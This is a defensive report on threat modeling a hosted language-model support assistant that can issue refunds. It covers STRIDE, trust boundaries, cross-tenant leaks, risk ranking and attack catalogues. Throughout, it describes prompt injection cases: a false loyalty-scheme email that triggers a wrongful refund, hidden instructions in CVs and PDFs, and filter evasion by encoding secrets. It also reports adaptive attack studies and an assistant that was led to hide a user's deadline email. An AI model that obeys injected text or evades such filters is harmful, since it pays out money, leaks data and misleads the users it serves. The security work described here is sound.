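# Threat modeling for a hosted AI service: finding unknown risks and deciding when to use outside red teams

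## What a threat model is and what a language model adds to it

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what could go wrong with it, what its makers will do about it, and how well they did that. Engineers usually write one while the system is still being designed, because a flaw in a diagram is easier to correct than a flaw in running software that other software depends on. The practice developed largely at Microsoft, where Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, urged every product team to identify threats at the design stage. They also distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities, and attacks, which people still confuse. A threat is anything that might happen, by malice or by accident, that would harm the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness.

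A hosted service is software that its operator runs and its customers use over a network. Many such services now use a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Some operators train their own model, and others rent one from a provider.

In this invented example, an operator sells a support assistant to 200 companies. Each company is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation whose data is held in the same service as other organisations' data. The assistant answers questions from the tenants' customers. It runs on a rented model, searches each tenant's documents, reads incoming email and can issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval.

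### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft and later wrote a textbook on it, organises the work around four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he gives practical reasons for the wording of each question.

The answer to *What are we working on?* is a description of the system, often a drawing. Shostack warns against asking "What are we building?" because it leads a team to re-examine the whole product, including the finished parts. Security changes are more likely to be made in the parts people are already changing. If the operator of the support assistant is adding the refund function this month, the answer might be a single page that traces a refund request from the customer's email to the payment system.

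*What can go wrong?* Shostack keeps the question plain so that executives and engineers can both answer it, and so that people don't spend the meeting arguing about what counts as a threat. For the assistant, someone might send an email whose text triggers a refund that isn't owed, or an answer to one tenant's customer might include a passage from another tenant's documents.

*What are we going to do about it?* Shostack does not ask "How are we going to fix that?" because a team can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. The operator could eliminate the refund threat by removing the refund function. It could also accept small losses or transfer them to the tenants by contract. The $200 limit only partly mitigates the threat because it caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments. At $200 each, 500 successful emails would cost $100,000.

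The question *Did we do a good job?* started as a mechanical check on whether the team had drawn a diagram, found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. Shostack has since widened it to include whether the participants would do the exercise again and whether, over the years, tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. The section *What is threat modeling?* in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, uses the phrase "a good enough job" instead. He sees the appeal for beginners but thinks the phrase draws attention away from the long term, since it is hard to tell what good enough would be. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues had already conceded in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft, that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

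### Data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Threat modelers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data that moves between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parties or components with different levels of trust. In the support assistant, one trust boundary is between the public internet and the mailbox it reads.

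Hernan and colleagues give some rules for spotting a bad diagram, using the example of a system that collects and analyses sales files. Their first diagram showed data flowing into the analysis database but no one reading it, because the customer had never mentioned the reader. The reader belongs in the diagram, even though a designer might call them out of scope, because someone who can read the database can also leak it. They also redrew the salespeople's laptops as outside parties with no internal detail, since an attacker can contact the server without using the official program.

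After finishing the diagram, the team checks each element for six kinds of threat. Their initials spell STRIDE, the mnemonic in Kohnfelder and Garg's article. Each kind damages one property that a secure system should have. The examples below adapt cases from those two articles and from Microsoft's current documentation.

| Category | Property it damages | Example in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
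| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker logs in with another user's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a file while it travels between two computers |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites a sales record, denies it, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A user opens a file that nobody gave her permission to read |
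| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker fills a database until it stops accepting new records |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user joins the administrators' group because the program never checks who is asking |

In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, all six categories apply to a process, but only some apply to other parts of a system. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation. Hernan and colleagues admit that the scheme has a gap, because parts that are each safe alone may be unsafe together, and threats often appear only when someone joins systems into a larger one. The support assistant is one of these larger systems, with a language model connecting a mailbox, a document search and a payment system.

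### What changes when a component is a language model

Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent language models without new symbols. He doubts that STRIDE always brings the threats specific to these models to mind, and offers a second mnemonic for them. The difficulty is in how a language model handles its input.

In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, hoping that the database will run it. A well-written program prevents this by passing the form's contents in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no such slot. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is only ever the next token. The support assistant's model receives the operator's standing instructions, the tenant's refund policy,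 a page of a manual and a stranger's email as the same kind of text.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model, for instance by telling the support assistant that the refund policy no longer applies. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in material that the model will read later, such as an email or a PDF. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.

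Jailbreaks are a close relative. A user tries to get the model past its own safety training, perhaps to obtain instructions for something dangerous. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, treat jailbreaks as a separate problem even where the tricks overlap, because the jailbreaker is the user and the injector is a third party acting against the user. (Their definition leaves out direct injection by a dishonest customer, which the operator of a refund system cannot afford to do.)

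In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that, for example, a certain phrase later triggers a chosen behaviour. Shostack, citing Souly and colleagues, says this takes roughly 250 documents across a wide range of model sizes. An operator that rents its model cannot change the training data, so it can only weigh the risk when choosing a model.

Document retrieval is an ordinary feature that opens a route for attacks. Before the model answers, the application searches a document store and copies relevant passages into the prompt, including any instructions hidden in them. Diana Kelley, security chief at the vendor Noma Security, says in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) that whether the model treats such content as an instruction depends on how the application builds the prompt and retrieves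 documents. Even without an attacker, a search that fails to filter by tenant puts one company's documents into another's answers.

A programmer can usually fix an injection flaw in ordinary software and prove that it is fixed. Defences for language models only lower the chance that an attack works, and their published results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

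Newer models resist indirect prompt injection better, but they still fail sometimes. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models of the 2025 generation. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. In one scenario, a fake marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, and the user saw nothing odd. The contestants knew the exact action they had to trigger and could read the conversation beforehand, which a real outsider seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

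Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models they attacked, held out in 66 of 100 scenarios, and each of the others held out in no more than 10. These numbers probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The team had switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models, and the attacker's goal was a harmless, irrelevant action, which a model's training against doing harm does little to prevent. Still, the result shows that a model that resists last year's attacks may not resist newer ones.

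Checks outside the model work better than the model's own defences, but they have limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary application code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can search for a known secret, but *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) describes getting round filters like this by having the model encode the secret or spell it out letter by letter. Nor can a filter catch a fraudulent refund this way, because the refund contains no telltale string. For tool use, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports attack success of 2.6% to 4.2% against Progent, a control that sits outside the model, but warns that its attack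 may have been weak.

If some attacks will get through, answering Shostack's third question is largely a matter of limiting what they can achieve. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and nccdavid would treat the model as a potential attacker. For the support assistant, this means asking what would happen if anyone able to send an email could directly trigger a $200 payout. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from issuing refunds without approval, which is a feature the operator is selling.

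A hosted model can respond differently to the same prompt, which complicates testing. Applications commonly pick each token partly at random, under a setting called temperature, but setting the temperature to zero does not make a hosted model repeatable. In a small check, *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) attributes such variation to the way providers process many customers' requests together. The other requests in the batch, or the particular processors that handle it, slightly change the numbers the model computes. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Suppose an injection works one time in twenty, independently each time. A tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance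 of never seeing it work, while an attacker who sends a hundred emails will almost certainly succeed.

The service's language model can also change, and its resistance to attack can change with it. Against the same attacker, with 150 attempts per scenario, Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 3% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash 31% and 3.8 Flash 34%. Moving from 3.6 to 3.7 would have greatly reduced an operator's exposure to this attacker without any change to the operator's own code. The next version could be less resistant, and a threat model that doesn't name the model version may describe a system that is no longer in use.

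### Threat models, red-team exercises, penetration tests and benchmarks

People use these four terms loosely, and in research papers "threat model" often means only the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. In the full sense, a threat model is a forecast. The support assistant's threat model might include "a customer's email makes the assistant pay a refund that the tenant does not owe", along with the planned response.

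A red team is a group of people who have permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, often with automated tools. Here they would try to make the forecast come true by writing emails and changing them after each failure until a refund went out or they ran out of time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the choice of target to hiring burglars to test a bank. A bank that fears a break-in at night gives them lockpicks, and one that fears someone deceiving staff at the counter gives them personnel files. A bank that equips them for the wrong attack gets a reassuring result about a danger it wasn't worried about.

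A penetration test is a permitted, time-limited search for exploitable flaws in the computers, accounts and code of a named system. A tester might log in as one tenant, alter an identifier in a request and see whether another tenant's document comes back. That flaw would be just as serious if the service contained no language model. Penetration testing overlaps with red teaming, and some firms sell both under either name. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* contrasts design-level work with responding to the "random" issues that penetration tests turn up. That description is a little unfair to the tests, but design-level work should still come first, because a team that has a threat model can tell the testers where to look.

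A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule. It might run 1,000 stored injection texts against the rented model and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal under stated conditions. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing model versions. CSET points out that each has a built-in threat model that its user cannot easily change, and that a static set of prompts may miss attacks that unfold over several turns or adapt to the replies. Even a large benchmark of chat prompts would not test the support assistant's mailbox.

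## Mapping the service and writing down the first threats

To map a service, a team lists the losses it cannot accept and the people who might cause them, then draws a diagram of how data moves. On the diagram, it marks who can write each piece of text that reaches the model and every action the model can cause. The team finds the first threats by considering which of those actions each writer's text could lead to. The support assistant used as an example in this report is invented, including its design, cases and figures.

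### Losses and the people who could cause them

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with what they are protecting, and to ask early which actions the system should never take. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) also starts from assets, so that a team can see how ordinary flaws and AI-specific ones affect the same asset. Starting from assets is also practical because the losses that would ruin a support business hardly change, even though lists of attacks change every month.

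A loss is more useful with a threshold. The operator of the support assistant might write:

- more than $5,000 in one day paid out in refunds that no tenant owed
- any part of one tenant's documents, emails or orders shown to another tenant or its customers
- a false statement about a refund or a product that a customer relies on
- more than four hours without answers for any tenant
- an incident whose cause the operator cannot reconstruct

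The next step is to list the people who could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. An outsider can email any tenant's support address for free. A paying tenant has an account and a document store, and may have a competitor on the same service. The author of a document may never use the service, but the model will read what they wrote if a tenant uploads it, as with a manufacturer's manual. Suppliers handle the prompts, and the operator's staff can read logs and change the model's instructions. Ordinary users cause losses by accident, for instance when a tenant's employee forwards the assistant's answer about a warranty as if a lawyer had checked it.

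Suppliers and ordinary users are easy to miss, even with a method designed for AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a small firm's service that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They found that the methods offered limited support for identifying supply-chain threats and security problems that centre on people. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi excluded overreliance by assuming that the model's outputs are trustworthy. That assumption keeps an academic case study manageable, but an operator that sells answers to 200 companies can't make it.

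### Drawing the service as it runs

The drawing should show the service as it runs now, which may differ from the design documents. One way to make it accurate is to trace a real email through the records until the reply goes out.

The support assistant receives emails and attachments in a mailbox, and a parser turns them into plain text. A prompt builder, which is ordinary code, joins that text to the operator's standing instructions, the tenant's refund policy, passages from a document search, the customer's order record and notes saved from earlier conversations. Chat messages from tenants' websites also go to the prompt builder. The prompt then goes to a router, an outside company that forwards each request to whichever host of the rented model has capacity. The model returns a reply or a request to use a tool, and a tool service sends the reply or calls the payment company. A cache keeps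 recent answers to save money. Logs keep every prompt and output for 30 days, and the operator's engineers search them when a tenant complains.

That is already more than a dozen flows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied an email service with 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows, and a healthcare system with 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 flows. A drawing of a similar service with only six arrows is probably missing something. A page of prose should go with the drawing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite work by Mbaka and colleagues in which written descriptions were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

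Teams can easily forget logs because customers never see them. The support assistant's logs hold every tenant's prompts in one place, so an engineer's stolen password could expose all 200 tenants. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) treats exposure through shared logging pipelines as something to measure separately from leaks through prompts. If the operator later has a model summarise the logs, strangers' emails will reach that model as well.

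The router can read every prompt and could alter an output on its way back, including a request for a refund. Planting decoy credentials in prompts is one way to find out whether the company running the router misuses what it sees. Renting the model also changes the diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran a ready-made model on their own machines and drew it as a process. If they had called a provider's model over the network, they would have drawn it as an outside party, and the main threats would have been someone impersonating the provider, perhaps with a stolen access key, and a lack of records to settle who did what.

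A diagram without trust boundaries shows where data goes but not where to check it. Shostack recalls a student who called a language model's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight boundaries, including one around the logs and one where new model versions arrive from a third party. They treated components inside a boundary as mutually trusted and concentrated on the flows that cross boundaries. This works badly for saved notes, which are on the operator's own servers, inside its boundary, but may contain a sentence that a stranger emailed last week. Microsoft treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary because trust assumptions build up there unnoticed. The drawing of the support assistant should therefore have a dotted line around the prompt builder, even though the operator owns everything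 on both sides of it.

### Marking who can write and what the model can do

The first mark goes on every text that reaches the model.

| Text in the prompt | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The operator's engineers, and the supplier of any ready-made tool |
| Refund policy | The tenant's administrators |
| Passages from documents | The tenant's staff, and the author of anything they upload |
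| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the support address |
| Chat messages | Any visitor to the tenant's website |
| Saved notes | The model, from text that earlier customers wrote |
| Order records | The tenant's shop, and the customer who fills in the delivery note |

Teams are likely to get the last two rows wrong. A customer can type anything into the delivery-note field of an order record, even though the record looks like data from a trusted database.

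The second mark goes on every action the model can cause, with the permissions that the action uses.

| Action | Permissions it uses | Limit enforced in code |
|---|---|---|
| Search documents | A service account that can read all 200 tenants' documents | A filter by tenant |
| Read order records | The tenant's shop account | None within that tenant |
| Send a reply | The tenant's email identity | Only to the person who wrote in |
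| Issue a refund | The tenant's payment account | $200 per refund, to the original card |
| Save a note | The assistant's own account | None |

These two marks matter most because an attack through the model needs both text that the attacker can write and an action worth causing. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) plots them on a grid, with the sources of the model's input on one axis and the places its output can reach on the other. He looks for people who can write to a source and would gain from what happens where the output goes.

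His working rule is to trust a model exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. A cautious team therefore assumes that any text in the prompt can influence any available action. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through programs that call language models, notes that this assumption never misses a real influence but also flags outputs that a given input did not affect. The support assistant has seven kinds of text and five actions, so the team has 35 pairs to consider.

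The permissions help to shorten the list, because the pairs to keep are those in which the writer gains a power, or sees data, that he didn't have before. If a tenant's administrator rewrites the refund policy so that the assistant pays out more, she gains no new power, since she could already make those payments from the tenant's own payment account. If a stranger's email has the same effect, he has gained control over payments that he had no authority to make. Security engineers would call the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists this problem among the familiar faults behind many practical failures of language-model systems.

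### From a customer's email to a wrongful refund

Suppose a customer bought a $180 coat 70 days ago from a tenant that accepts returns for 30 days. She writes to ask for a refund and cites a new loyalty scheme that does not exist. She says it extends the return period to 90 days and that support staff should approve such requests without referring them to anyone else.

The mailbox accepts the email because it accepts email from anyone. The parser extracts the text, and the prompt builder places it beside the real refund policy. The model may treat the loyalty scheme as genuine and request a refund. If it does, the tool service confirms that $180 is under the limit and that the money will go to the original card. The payment company receives a valid request from the tenant's account and pays.

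Every component worked as its designers intended, and Hernan and colleagues admitted that STRIDE can miss such cases. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* gives a similar example, in which a review of an email-reading assistant approves the mailbox and the document search separately but misses the multi-step attack. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and colleagues that found that even for ordinary software, STRIDE is slow to apply and analysts using it tend to miss threats.

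The email also does not have to look like an attack. Shostack imagines an expense claim that contains no command to ignore the model's instructions but includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' occasional out-of-policy expenses than to argue.

The map also shows what limits the damage. Refunds go only to the original card, so the attacker must have a real order or control the account of someone who does. The map also shows that the tool service could stop this refund, whatever the email said, by comparing the order date with the tenant's return period. That check would also block the exceptions tenants like to make for good customers, unless a person approved them.

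Similar paths exist in real products. Willison (2025) describes a proof-of-concept attack by the security firm Cato on Atlassian, which makes software for support teams. An outsider submits a support ticket with hidden instructions, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the instructions run with the employee's privileges. Data can then leak through the ticket. Hackers also took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, which could reset passwords, according to Arthur's *When the Help Desk Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026), a vendor's column that relies on reports in 404 Media and The Guardian.

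### From one tenant to another

This path starts at the first row of the action table, where the search account can read every tenant's documents. When one tenant's customer asks about wholesale discounts, the search should return only that tenant's price list. Whether it does depends on the filter, which depends on who fills in the tenant's name.

If the model fills in the tenant's name in its search request, text in an email can cause it to enter a competitor's name instead. Brauchler advises developers to tie the user's permissions to each tool call in the application's own code, where the model can neither see nor change them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant and that the search, the cache and the model service each check that token.

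The cache needs its own check because it can leak data without an attack, even when the search filter works. Suppose it looks up stored answers by the question's wording alone. If a customer of one tenant asks about wholesale discounts, a customer of another tenant who later asks in the same words could receive the first tenant's answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists this fault alongside routing errors, errors when a backup system takes over, and shared memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a memory index that mixes up identities can similarly return one user's private notes to another, especially where only a label separates the tenants.

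Asana, which sells work-management software, had an accident of this kind in 2025. On June 4 it found a bug in the server that connects AI tools to its customers' data. UpGuard (2025) reports that users may have been able to see other organisations' projects and tasks, and that no outside attack was involved. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the exposure lasted about a month.

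*Securing the Agent* (2026) tested for such leaks by setting up three artificial tenants, each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. It then sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents, and measured the share that returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. The operator could run the same test with invented tenants and put a unique phrase in every document to make leaks easy to recognise. The operator should repeat the test with a full cache and while a backup system is taking over, because a test under light load won't reveal the faults that occur in those conditions.

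A test that finds no leak is evidence only about the route it tested. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* describes an experiment in which each tenant had its own instance of the model and no attack prompt drew out another tenant's data. All the attacks went through prompts, so the experiment did not test whether data could leak through the logs.

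### Writing a threat that someone can test

"A customer could abuse the refund function" is true, but a tester can't do much with it. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, complain that the threats such exercises produce are usually "abstract and vague", which makes them hard to rank as well. They write each threat as a precondition, an execution and a final impact. The cache fault fits this form well:

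- **Precondition:** the cache stores answers without the tenant's identifier.
- **Execution:** customers of two tenants ask the same question within an hour.
- **Impact:** the second customer receives confidential text from the first tenant.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exact form, called a threat snapshot, for threats that act through the model. A model can be treated as having no memory between calls, so everything that matters from earlier steps is in the context, meaning all the text and the list of tools that the application sends each time. A team can therefore capture the service's state just before one call and attack that call without rebuilding the rest of the service.

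A snapshot has two parts. The agent state describes the application, the moment of the attack and the complete context, written C. The threat description gives the attacker's route and goal, a rule for inserting an attack text *a* into C to make a poisoned context C′(*a*), and a rule for scoring the model's output on C′(*a*) from 0 to 1. In one example, a user uploads a PDF about a company called PonziCorp to an AI investment adviser. The attacker has hidden text in the PDF, and the attack succeeds if the report's recommendation field contains the positive verdict the attacker wanted, so two testers would score the output the same way.

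The wrongful refund could look like this:

| Part | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent | Support assistant with document search and refunds of up to $200 |
| State | Answering a return request for an order 70 days old, where the tenant allows 30 days |
| Context | The full prompt, copied from the running service with test data in place of real customers' data |
| Attacker's access | One email from the customer's own address, with no view of the prompt |
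| Goal | A $180 refund that the policy forbids |
| Insertion | The attack text replaces the body of the email |
| Test of success | 1 if the output requests a refund for that order, otherwise 0 |

The test checks the tool request because a model can write that it has refunded the money without doing so. That false statement is a separate loss on the operator's list and needs its own snapshot. The team should also run the same context with an honest email. If the assistant refunds the 70-day-old order when a customer simply asks, it is breaking the policy without any injection. Bazinska and colleagues ran each attack in their benchmark five times because the same context can produce different outputs.

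Some attacks need several calls. A customer might send one email that makes the assistant save a false note about her, and a second that uses the note to get a refund. Bazinska and colleagues would write one snapshot for each step and take the lower of the two scores as a lower bound on the overall risk, since other routes may also succeed. For a single route, the lower score overstates the risk. If the first email gets the note saved in 50% of attempts, and the second gets the refund in 30% of the cases where the note is in place, an attacker who tries each once succeeds 15% of the time.

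A snapshot also starts with the attack text already in the context. This suits the mailbox, which passes every email on. For a poisoned manual, someone still has to find out how often the search would retrieve it, which Bazinska and colleagues say their method cannot estimate.

### Ranking by impact and likelihood

A first session usually produces more threats than a team can handle at once. Teams commonly rank them by scoring impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Nagaraja and Bahsi do this for their healthcare system, scoring each risk by its most feasible path so that harder paths don't lower the score. Their impact scale runs from no clinical harm to life-threatening harm, so the operator of the support assistant would have to write its own.

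Multiplying impact by likelihood can rank a nuisance above a threat that could end the business. Suppose the operator gives wrongful refunds an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 4, and gives a leak between tenants while a backup system takes over an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. The refunds score 8 and the leak scores only 5. These scores also have little meaning, because a likelihood of 4 isn't necessarily four times a likelihood of 1.

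Microsoft argues that the method gives false comfort in very large services, where behaviour that appears once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It suggests setting priority by impact and using likelihood to shape the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. The support assistant handles only 20,000 messages a day, so a one-in-a-million fault would appear about every 50 days, which is still too often if the fault exposes a tenant's data.

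Likelihood scores are least reliable for attacks that have no record. On Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale, a 4 means known techniques exist, and a 5 means the exploit is trivial or has been seen in the field. An attack that nobody has described tends to score 3 or less. If a researcher then publishes it, its score rises even though the service is no weaker than before. Attackers also don't send messages at random, so a wording that works stops being rare once someone finds it and sends it again.

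Test results help, but they depend on the quality of the attacks. Bazinska and colleagues collected 194,331 attacks from 947 people in a game built around their snapshots. The 210 strongest, which they used for the benchmark, scored an average of 0.56 across models, while the attacks they released publicly averaged 0.18. A team that tested with the public set could judge its service to be about three times as safe as it would with the stronger attacks.

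It is more honest to record the basis of each likelihood score beside it: tested here, seen in our own logs, seen elsewhere, or a guess. The team can then rank threats by impact and use the map to order those of similar impact, putting first the ones with few preconditions and many possible writers. The drawback is that anything that touches tenants' data goes to the top, so the team may spend weeks on remote possibilities and neglect lower-impact problems that are already happening, such as customers collecting refunds they aren't owed.

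For the support assistant, the leak through the cache would come first. Its impact is severe and it needs no attacker; Asana's case shows that software can expose one customer's data to another by accident. Tampering by the router would come next, though its score is based on a guess. A single wrongful refund would rank low, but 25 refunds of $200 reach the operator's $5,000 threshold, and the tool service has no daily cap. Until it has one, wrongful refunds also belong near the top. The operator should test the high-impact threats whose scores are based on guesses before spending more time adjusting those scores.

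## Using catalogues of known AI attacks, and how well they work

The team used a map and its own reasoning to identify the first threats to the support assistant. An attack catalogue, a published list of known threats or attack techniques, lets the team compare those threats with what other people have already seen or tried. One catalogue has eight headings and another has more than a hundred techniques, so the choice depends partly on how much time the team has.

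### The main catalogues

The shortest catalogue is PHANTOM-B, which Shostack published in July 2026. Its eight headings are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as if it had human motives), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Shostack wrote it for teams that call a model, whether they run it themselves or rent it, and left out threats that concern only the people who train one. He also left out defences, which he says change faster than the threats.

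The headings in PHANTOM-B are meant to help a team think of threats rather than classify them. For example, a team reads "hallucination", asks what would happen if the assistant invented a refund policy, and writes down the answer. It doesn't matter if the resulting threat fits two headings or none. PHANTOM-B covers only the parts of a system that involve the model, so the team still needs STRIDE for the system as a whole.

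OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. The third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications came out in August 2026. Each entry explains a risk and gives attack scenarios and mitigations. The list is for developers, architects, security teams and heads of security (OWASP, 2026). According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but changed the rank of eight. Excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth to third.

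OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the list for LLM applications treats the model as a component inside an application, while the list for agents treats it as an actor with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The support assistant issues refunds and saves notes, so its operator needs both lists.

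OWASP's rankings are a poor guide to any one operator's priorities. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its experts' vote against a record of incidents for the first time. Invicti reports that the record had 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work so hard to prevent injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injection did less harm than practitioners fear, or if operators that paid a few wrongful refunds never reported them.

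Misinformation had the opposite mismatch. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh. The support assistant's operator lists a false statement about a refund as an unacceptable loss, so it shouldn't wait to address misinformation until it has dealt with six other categories.

MITRE ATLAS is much larger. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, such as getting initial access. It then lists techniques, which are ways of achieving each tactic. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counts 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

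Each ATLAS technique has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The levels are feasible, demonstrated and realized. A feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts the matrix by maturity. It also describes code, planned for public release, that will let defenders act out attacks from ATLAS, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

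Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends considering ATLAS because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Working through ATLAS's 101 techniques can also become a checkbox exercise, especially if teams have to report the percentage they have covered.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It helps settle terms, for instance when two testers disagree about whether an attack is poisoning or injection. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a map that places risks on the parts of an AI system. MAESTRO, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system of agents into seven layers and lists threats for each.

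| Catalogue | Mainly for | Unit listed | Detail | Effort to learn / to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B (July 2026) | Teams that call a model | 8 prompts | Low | Low / low |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (August 2026) | Developers, architects, security teams | 10 ranked risks | High | Low / medium |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) | Teams whose model acts through tools | 10 risks | Not rated | Not rated |
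| MITRE ATLAS (updated monthly) | Red teams, security analysts, machine-learning engineers | 101 techniques under 16 tactics | High | High / high |
| NIST's taxonomy | People who need exact terms | Classes of attack | Not rated | Not rated |
| Google SAIF | Engineers who work on language models | Risks by component | High | Medium / low |
| MAESTRO | Designers of systems with several agents | Threats by layer | Not rated | Very high / high |

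The ratings of detail and effort are Shostack's own judgement, from a comparison he published with PHANTOM-B. He reports no trials or timings to support them, and PHANTOM-B is his own tool. His rating of the OWASP list also predates the August edition. He marks MAESTRO's detail as "not evaluated" but rates the effort to learn it as very high because it does not use the four-question framework he promotes. The broad ordering is still believable, since eight headings take less time to read than 101 techniques. Shostack's advice is to try PHANTOM-B and see.

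### Combining a short list with a detailed one

A sensible approach is to use the short list first to think of threats, then the detailed catalogues to add what is missing. This recommendation is based on how the catalogues are built, because no trial has compared it with the alternatives.

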